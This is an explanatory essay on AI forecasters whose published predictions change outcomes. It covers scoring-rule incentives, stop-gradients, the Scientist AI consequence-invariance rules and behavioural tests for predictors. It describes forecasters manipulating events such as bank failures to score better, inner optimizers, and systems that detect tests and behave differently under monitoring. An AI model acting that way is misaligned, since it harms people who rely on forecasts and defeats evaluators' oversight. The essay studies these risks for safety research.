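But the forecaster can then influence which action people choose. Suppose a regulator wants a bank to survive and can arrange either a merger, which gives it a 0.5 chance, or a loan, which gives it a 0.25 chance. She uses the logarithmic rule to score the forecast for the action she takes. If the forecaster is honest, she picks the merger and his expected loss is 0.69. If he claims that the merger would give only a 0.2 chance of survival, she picks the loan, and nobody ever tests his false claim. His expected loss falls to 0.56 because the bank's fate is easier to predict under the loan. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm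 proved in 2010 that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets the regulator reliably choose the action she would prefer if she knew the truth.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that a second forecaster can solve this problem. Each forecaster's score is his own accuracy minus his rival's, so if one makes the bank more predictable, both become equally more accurate and neither one's score changes. The regulator also follows an "optimistic" rule. She takes the most favourable forecast she has received for each action, then chooses the action with the best forecast.

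Suppose both forecasters claim that the merger gives a 0.2 chance of survival. The regulator picks the loan, and if both are honest about the loan, both score zero. But if one forecaster honestly reported 0.5 for the merger, she would choose it and he would beat his rival by 0.22 on average. If one forecaster instead exaggerates the loan's chance of survival to 0.9, the regulator chooses the loan and his honest rival beats him by 1.19. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster gains by changing only his own, the regulator takes her preferred action and gets honest forecasts about it.

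Hudson also proves that averaging the two forecasts works if the regulator's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Only zero-sum competition has these properties. In a toy environment, training on this score improved both the forecasts and the regulator's results. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster and more fully than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

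The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities and play an equilibrium. Forecasts about actions the regulator doesn't take need not be accurate, although a rival can exploit very large lies. A stricter version always chooses an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This gives each forecaster a reason to be honest about every action, but it depends heavily on the assumption that they know the true probabilities.

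The competition also needs forecasters who can give different answers. Two copies of a deterministic predictor always give the same answer to a query, so each scores zero whether or not that answer is honest. The proof is about what one forecaster gains by changing his report while the other's stays fixed, which can't happen with copies. A builder would have to train the two separately, and both could still make the same error if their training shared data and methods.

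### Training that treats the reaction as fixed

These results concern systems that pick the report with the best score. Training needn't produce such a system, even if it uses the same score. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the output a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a published forecast, the full derivative of the expected Brier loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = 2\big(q - f(q)\big) + f'(q)\,(1 - 2q).$$

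The first term corrects the forecast towards the event. The second accounts for how the forecast changes the event. For the first bank, the two terms are *q* − 0.6 and 0.5 − *q*. They add up to −0.1 for every *q*, so full gradient descent raises the forecast to 1.

A programmer can remove the second term with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating the derivative. The derivative is then zero only where *q* = *f*(*q*), and the first bank's forecast settles at 0.60. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes omits the second term automatically, because a recorded failure is already a fixed number when the program calculates the loss. Reinforcement learning, which tries different answers and strengthens those that scored well, brings the second term back even though nobody calculates the slope of *f*.

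The stop-gradient makes the forecast honest but doesn't determine which honest forecast training reaches. In the bank-run case, as with repeated correction, training ends at 0.05 if it starts below 0.50 and at 0.95 if it starts above. New networks often give answers close to one half, so the first few records or the random starting weights could determine whether there is a run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this may still be safer than maximising the score, because the result depends on accidents and doesn't serve a goal. That is a fair point about hidden aims, but the depositors could still lose their money.

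Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general version of this distinction in 2020, for models whose predictions change the data they are scored on. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data its own predictions produce. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the current model produces. For the first bank under the Brier loss, the optimal forecast is 1.00 and the stable forecast is 0.60. With a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

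Repeatedly retraining on the data produced by the last model can lead to a stable forecast. For a single probability, this replaces *q* with *f*(*q*) each time, which is the repeated correction that took the first bank from 0.30 towards 0.60. It converges from any starting forecast if the slope of *f* stays between −*k* and *k* for some *k* below 1. Small gradient steps can converge when full retraining doesn't. Repeated correction never settled with *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, but steps that each cover a fifth of the gap between *q* and *f*(*q*) move the forecast from 0.3 to 0.38, then 0.428, and on towards 0.5.

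Prediction markets can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point. A small trader can hardly change the price, so she has little reason to consider how the price affects the event.

### How the incentive can return

Hudson lists several ways a model could start to exploit its influence even if no gradient runs through the event. The model might search over possible answers and compare their expected scores. It might learn from historical data, where its answers had no effect, and generalise badly once it can influence outcomes. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

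The remaining way is selection between models. Hudson cites 2020 work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike on population-based training, in which developers train many networks at once and copy the most successful ones. Suppose a company has two models, both trained with a stop-gradient. One publishes 0.60 for banks like the first, and the other happens to publish 1. If the company tests each on about 425 separate banks, it should expect losses of 0.24 for the honest model and 0.20 for the other, a difference of about twice the standard error. If it keeps the model with the better live record, it will probably keep the one that makes banks fail. Customers who choose between rival forecasters by their track records have the same effect, even if no developer looks at a live score.

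### Keeping consequences out of training

The Scientist AI design includes a training rule that is meant to block these routes. Under Requirement 3.36 of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of its released answers, whether real, predicted or desired. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer at the World Cup who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

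The rule still allows training on questions about consequences, such as how depositors will react to a warning. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to do this by splitting the objective into two parts. The first part learns explanations of the fixed data. The second uses those explanations to forecast future events, and a stop-gradient prevents the forecasts from altering the explanations. They have not yet shown that this construction meets their formal version of the requirement.

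An assessor also has to look beyond a single training run. The design allows developers to add later outcomes to the data for the next run. But if they use live accuracy to decide which versions to keep, they select for consequences as the company with two models did, even if every run follows the rule. The paper's general description of consequence-invariance rules this out, but an assessor who checked only the training code might miss it.

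### A test based on symmetry

The formal version starts from the idea of shuffling the future. A shuffle, written σ, relabels possible worlds one-to-one, leaves the past alone, and preserves every prior probability. Swapping heads and tails for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin is a simple example. According to Definition 5.2, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

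A Predictor passes for this shuffle if it gives heads and tails 0.5 each, but fails if it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. An objective is invariant if it gives *Q* and its shuffled version the same loss. A training process is invariant if an update from one Predictor to another is as likely as the update between their shuffled versions.

Proposition 5.3 says that the posterior passes. The past determines the data, so a shuffle leaves them alone, and it preserves the prior by definition. Therefore

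$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma x \wedge \sigma y \wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D_n)} = \frac{P_0(x \wedge y \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x).$$

Passing doesn't make a Predictor good, since one that answers 0.5 to everything also passes. Bengio and colleagues also don't expect a real network to pass at every stage, because its errors won't be symmetrical. They require only the objective and the training process to be invariant.

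Their main example is the counter that steps left or right with a probability that depends on the released forecast. Swapping left with right and replacing each released forecast p with 1 − p gives a mirror-image world with the same prior probability. An invariant Predictor that assigns probability 0.7 to a step right at position −3 must therefore assign 0.3 at position +3. It can't steer the counter towards +5 from both positions, because that would require a forecast above one half at each. The reversed inequality in the printed formula changes which way a forecast pushes the counter, but the mirror argument works either way.

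The same example shows the limits of the test. Forecasts of 0.7 at −3 and 0.3 at +3 pass even though they steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The result also depends on a uniform prior over the system's released answers. If the prior put all its weight on releasing 0.7 everywhere, the mirror swap would no longer preserve the prior, and the posterior would be 0.7 everywhere. A system that released this answer would satisfy the definition while moving the counter an expected 40 places to the right in 100 steps.

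A related gap affects the incentive in the bank examples. Suppose someone trains a Predictor on live outcomes with the Brier loss, which Requirement 3.36 forbids. In the bank-run case, the expected loss is equally low for answers of 0.05 and 0.95 and higher for 0.50. These losses stay the same if we swap failure with survival and replace each probability p with 1 − p. If the prior is also symmetrical, the objective passes this check even though it rewards the Predictor for making banks predictable. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding consequences breaks the symmetry, but their argument concerns rewards that favour one of two outcomes with the same prior probability. They acknowledge that the exact relation between the written rule and the formal one needs more work. For now, an auditor should check the written rule directly in the training code.

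The definition is also hard to apply to ordinary events. Suppose a bank's fate depends on ten equally likely random values, and the first three lead to failure. Swapping the third value with the fourth preserves the prior but turns "the bank fails" into "the random value is the first, second or fourth". If nobody can state that event in a query, the test does not constrain the forecast for the bank. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection grows with the number of such symmetries that queries can express, and that their requirement is difficult to certify from a system's answers alone.

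### Goals that training never rewarded

Even if training never rewards consequences, it might produce a network that contains an *inner optimizer*, a search process with its own objective. Such a network could answer almost every training question well and misjudge only the few that mattered for that objective.

A network that matched the posterior exactly would leave no room for such misjudgments. For real networks, which only approximate it, Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous errors are rare. They group Predictors into narrow bands with similar losses and call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded release policy raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount. Their Theorem 5.26 then says

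$$\text{probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor} \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the fraction in a band. If the fraction were one in a trillion and training multiplied it by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

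The proof only averages over bands, so the result depends mainly on the two factors. To show why the first should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the Predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They call the number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

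Independence matters here because a network's errors can share a cause. A network that had learned to read distress as sarcasm might make all 10,000 mistakes at once. If one network in a million had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a million. An inner optimizer would be a shared cause too, so multiplying small probabilities doesn't answer the worry about it. The relevant fraction is also the one among networks that are already accurate. Random networks almost never are, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about the accurate ones.

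A more detailed bound in the paper's appendix uses geometry instead of multiplication. Dangerous errors must point in a few particular directions in a space with a vast number of dimensions, so few networks in a band should have them. This rarity is an assumption, which the appendix doesn't derive for any real network. According to the appendix, the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss. The bound also assumes that training favours some networks in a band over others only through features such as gradients and curvature. The claim that these features rarely pick out dangerous networks is plausible because nothing in training rewards danger, but that doesn't prove it.

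The paper has a simpler fallback. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the whole system approaches the safety of a guardrail that uses exact posterior probabilities. This fallback doesn't need the assumption about how much training favours dangerous networks, but it requires the Predictor to converge, so it gives no guarantee for a network whose training stopped earlier. Someone must also check that the ideal guardrail is safe over a whole deployment.

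The rarity argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Escaping human control would plausibly take many errors, but a single moderate error could cause a bank run if the Predictor underestimates the danger of releasing 0.95 and the scaffold publishes that number.

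## Testing whether a predictor picks answers for their effects

No available argument about training rules out every harmful error, so an assessor will also want to test the finished system. A track record is a poor test because self-fulfilling forecasts turn out to be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding checks, such as calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Some of these predictions exactly match the resulting probabilities but explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the bank-run case, for example, a forecast of 0.50 for every bank is self-fulfilling. Forecasts of 0.05 for half the banks and 0.95 for the other half are also self-fulfilling, but they explain 81% of the variance.

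It is more useful to change how strongly the answer affects the outcome, and see how the answer changes.

### Changing the strength of the response

Suppose a bank fails with probability *f*(*q*) = 0.3 + *bq* after a public forecast of *q*. The tester simulates the depositors, sets the strength of their reaction *b*, and tells the system what it is. The system gives its forecast, the simulated depositors read it, and the tester records the number. Four ways of arriving at an answer give these results:

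| System | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-release forecaster: assumes nobody will hear the answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Averaging forecaster: treats all its possible reports as equally likely | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Fixed-point reporter: gives the answer that stays correct | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Score-maximiser: gives the answer with the lowest expected Brier loss | 0.30 | 0.333 | 1.00 |

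All four agree when the answer has no influence, so tests on historical data can't distinguish them. Such tests also can't detect the failure Hudson describes, in which a model learns from historical data and starts to exploit its influence once it has some.

The tester also has to choose the other values of *b* carefully. At *b* = 0.4, the averaging forecaster, the fixed-point reporter and the score-maximiser all answer 0.50. At *b* = 0.47, the averaging forecaster answers 0.535, the fixed-point reporter 0.57 and the score-maximiser 1.00. The score-maximiser's jump from 0.50 to 1.00 is easier to detect than the small differences at *b* = 0.2.

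An honest predictor could never give some answers. With *b* = 0.5, the probability of failure is between 0.30 and 0.80 whatever anyone publishes, so no expectation about publication could justify an answer of 1.00. An answer of 0.333 at *b* = 0.2 is more ambiguous, because it could come from a score-maximiser or from an honest predictor that expects somebody to publish 0.167. The tester can distinguish them by also asking what the system expects people to publish.

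This test can also reveal a system that favours bank survival. If the system minimises its Brier loss plus a penalty of 0.3 for each failure, it answers 0.30, 0.283 and 0 at the three values of *b*. The last two answers are below 0.30, the lowest failure probability that any forecast could produce.

The test needs a control in which the tester states the same *b* but deletes the answer before any depositor reads it. If the system knows about the deletion, all four rules give 0.30. A system that still answers 0.60 is reacting to the number in the prompt even when its answer can have no effect.

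### Swapping the outcomes of two equally accurate answers

A system could give 0.30, 0.375 and 0.60 in this test and still have a goal. If it always reports a fixed point, it can act on a preference about outcomes only when there are several to choose from. So the tester also needs a case with at least two equally accurate answers, such as the bank-run case, where 0.05 and 0.95 have the same expected loss.

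One could ask such a system how likely the bank is to fail, and then how likely it is to survive. The response curve is the same for both questions. A system that always takes the smaller correct answer would answer 0.05 both times, which keeps depositors calm when the question is about failure but starts a run when it is about survival. A system that prefers survival would answer 0.05 and then 0.95. Those answers wouldn't prove that preference, though, because a harmless system would also reach them if it started from the fact that most banks survive and corrected its forecast until it stopped changing.

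An artificial event with no history avoids this problem. Suppose a lamp will turn either red or green, with equal probability if nobody publishes a forecast. If the system publishes a probability *q* for red, the lamp turns red with probability 2*q* − 0.5, limited to between 0.05 and 0.95. The tester tosses a coin to decide which colour will trigger a rescue for a struggling bank, tells the system the result, and asks how likely red is.

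| System | Red triggers the rescue | Green triggers the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller of the two answers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Picks one of the two at random | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.05 or 0.95 |
| Wants the rescue | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wants to prevent the rescue | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An answer that consistently changes with the rescue is a sign of a goal. A system that picks at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of favouring the rescue in all ten trials. A constant answer of 0.05 could come from a habit of giving small numbers or from a preference for green, and the tester can tell which by asking about green instead.

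The coin toss also has the kind of symmetry that consequence-invariance relies on, which ordinary events seldom have. In another toy case, from Bengio and colleagues, a random draw shifts a value's starting point on a circle, and the value then moves around the circle. An invariant Predictor can't steer the value towards any particular position, because a different draw would have put another position in the same place.

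The lamp test can't replace the response-strength test. A score-maximiser with no other preference passes the lamp test, because the two answers have the same expected loss. The bank test catches that system but misses a system that uses outcomes only to break ties.

In the Scientist AI design, the tester should apply the swap separately to the Predictor and to the whole system. The scaffold may be explicitly designed to choose the safer of two fixed points, so the released answer may change when the rescue colour is swapped. The Predictor's plain report may also change, because it forecasts what the scaffold will release. But its estimate of the probability of red *if 0.05 is released* should be 0.05 whichever colour triggers the rescue. If that estimate changes, the Predictor is misjudging an answer's effect, and the error depends on what the answer would bring about.

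Users can also avoid depending on how a system breaks ties. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model reports fixed points, users could try to use it only where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable.

### Whether adapting to one's own influence makes a system an agent

The response-strength test resembles a proposed definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

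The main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gives it a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. If the probability of moving as intended fell to 0.25, choosing right would give it only a 0.30 chance and choosing left would give it 0.70, so a mouse that knew about the change would switch to the left.

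The mouse has to know about the change, either from repeated trials or because somebody told it. This is why the tester tells the predictor the value of *b*. The tester can't learn anything about how the predictor chose its forecast by secretly changing *b* afterward.

The fixed-point reporter seems to meet this definition, because its answer rises from 0.30 to 0.60 as its influence grows. Kenton and colleagues also give a stricter formal version. A system's output counts as a decision only if it responds to changes in how some target variable comes about, and if this response disappears once the output no longer affects anything. The mouse meets this version, because it would have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved if its choice made no difference to where it ended up.

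The fixed-point reporter doesn't pass if the target variable is the bank's failure. Suppose nobody will read the answer, so it has no effects, and the bank's underlying probability of failure rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The report still rises from 0.3 to 0.4 because the fact it describes has changed, as a rain forecast would if rain became more likely.

Whether the score-maximiser counts as an agent depends on what the model of the situation includes. If the model includes the forecaster's score, removing all the effects of its answer also removes the effect on the score. The score-maximiser then has no reason to prefer any answer, so its response disappears and it counts as an agent whose objective is the score. The fixed-point reporter still solves the same equation. If the model leaves out the score, even the score-maximiser seems only to follow the probability of failure. Kenton and colleagues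 acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. An assessor who models the depositors and the bank but leaves out the score could therefore fail to recognise the score-maximiser as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case from reinforcement learning. A "critic" estimates the reward from each possible action, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's only objective is to make its estimate match the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues count the critic and the actor as separate agents. They warn that a diagram that doesn't treat the actor as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. A pure predictor whose readers act on its forecasts has a similar structure, so an assessor's model should include those readers. However, the resemblance is limited because the critic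 optimises its accuracy, which a pure predictor need not do.

How a system was made can also matter. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent, and likewise a reinforcement-learning system together with its training. Similarly, a frozen predictor could ignore any value of *b* in the query and still give answers that training selected for their effects.

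A developer could test for this by training separate copies of a small predictor on simulated banks with different values of *b* and comparing the results. The copies should approach the score-maximiser's answers if training uses the full gradient of the Brier loss, or the fixed points if it uses a stop-gradient. Any other pattern would be a reason to look for another influence on training.

The short form of the definition is too broad because it also covers an honest reporter. Any accurate public forecast of an event that responds to forecasts has to change when the response changes. By contrast, if the scaffold picks the fixed point with the lower risk of harm, it chooses that answer for its effects, and would pick the other fixed point if the effects were reversed.

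### Experiments with language models

Researchers have put language models in situations where their forecasts move the outcome, mostly to compare them with people in laboratory markets. In the experiment by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, six copies of a model forecast a price in each of 50 rounds and earned more when their forecasts were closer. The price depended on the average forecast $\bar{p}$:

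$$\text{positive feedback: } \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar{p}+3), \qquad \text{negative feedback: } \tfrac{20}{21}(123-\bar{p}),$$

plus a little random noise. In both markets, a shared forecast of 60 is correct apart from the noise. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the researchers queried in early 2024 and told which kind of feedback applied. With a memory of at least three rounds and highly variable answers, the models showed a pattern similar to that of human groups. Prices converged quickly on 60, with oscillations, under negative feedback and more slowly under positive feedback.

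*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, in a harder market. Higher forecasts again raised the price with a slope of 20/21, and the asset's fundamental value was still 60. But each forecast was for the following round, and the models didn't know the exact price equation. With some models, the price settled near 60. Others produced speculative bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Markets that mixed different models were unpredictable, and identical set-ups led to stable prices in some runs and repeated bubbles in others.

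These results show that language models often don't find the stable forecast, even in a simple market. They are much weaker evidence on whether models pick forecasts for their effects. In the experiment by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the noise is the same size at every price, so a forecaster can't make the price more predictable by moving it. The forecast that earns the most is the one that comes true, so a score-maximiser and a fixed-point reporter would give the same answer.

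An agent in the *Machine Spirits* market can gain by influencing the price. Today's forecasts help set today's price, which determines how much yesterday's forecasts earn. An agent that forecast too high yesterday could raise today's forecast by 6.3 to lift the price by 1, although that might make today's forecast less accurate. Saxena and colleagues report that advanced models in mixed markets adapted to the other agents and sometimes earned more by exploiting less sophisticated ones, while making prices more volatile. Gemini-3-Flash appeared to reason about what the others were thinking. These results could be a sign that models chose forecasts for their effects, but a model that only got better at predicting the other agents could also earn more.

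Neither experiment gradually changes the strength of the response or swaps which outcome follows from which answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reverse the direction of the response but keep its size the same. A tester could easily adapt the design by giving one model a yes-or-no event and stating *b*. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should repeat each question. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 would have a standard error of 0.02. That would barely separate 0.375 from 0.333 at *b* = 0.2, but easily separate 0.60 from 1.00 at *b* = 0.5.

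Even then, the result would apply only to that model under that prompt. The instructions given to the models in these markets tied their earnings to accuracy, so they were not pure predictors. A model that answered 1.00 might be following those instructions correctly.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

A system that passes every test might still fail on queries that nobody tried. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 queries at random from those the system will face and finds no violation. With 95% confidence, the true rate of violations is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 violations in a million queries. This bound doesn't help if the violations occur mainly in situations that didn't exist during testing. The lamp test also covers only the outcomes the tester attaches to the colours. A system that doesn't choose answers for their effect on bank rescues might still choose them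 for other effects.

The system might also detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite recent work documenting AI systems that behave safely during monitored evaluations and differently in deployment. A Predictor with no memory could do this too, because it could detect a test from the context in a single query. A query about a lamp whose colour depends on a published number looks very much like a test.

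An honest predictor can also behave differently in a test. If it works out that the depositors are fictional and that nobody will read its answer, the accurate forecast may be the no-release answer of 0.30, whatever value of *b* the tester has stated. The simulated depositors therefore have to react to the predictor's actual answer, and the query should make clear that it is about their bank.

More realistic tests are harder for a system to recognise as tests, but they affect real people. A company could use a harmless event, such as whether a meeting room will be full at noon, and show the forecast to nobody, a fifth of the staff or half of them. It would have to estimate how staff respond to the forecast from attendance records, because it can't set *b* exactly for real employees. A system could behave well in this test and still manipulate forecasts about banks.

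Bengio and colleagues accept a similar limit on evidence for their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training losses. They propose trying to falsify it by training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

Suppose testers are checking the claim that at most one network in a trillion is dangerous, and they find no dangerous networks among a million drawn at random from a band. Assuming they would recognise a dangerous network when they examined it, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous fraction in that band is below about three in a million. Even if the same limit held in every other band, the safety theorem would allow a 0.3% chance of a dangerous Predictor if training could multiply that fraction by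 a thousand.

Sampling the networks is also difficult, because random starting weights almost never produce an accurate one. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding noise to the training steps, so that training keeps moving among networks with similar losses. They say certification would need either carefully calibrated samples of this kind or a structural argument for why dangerous networks are rare.
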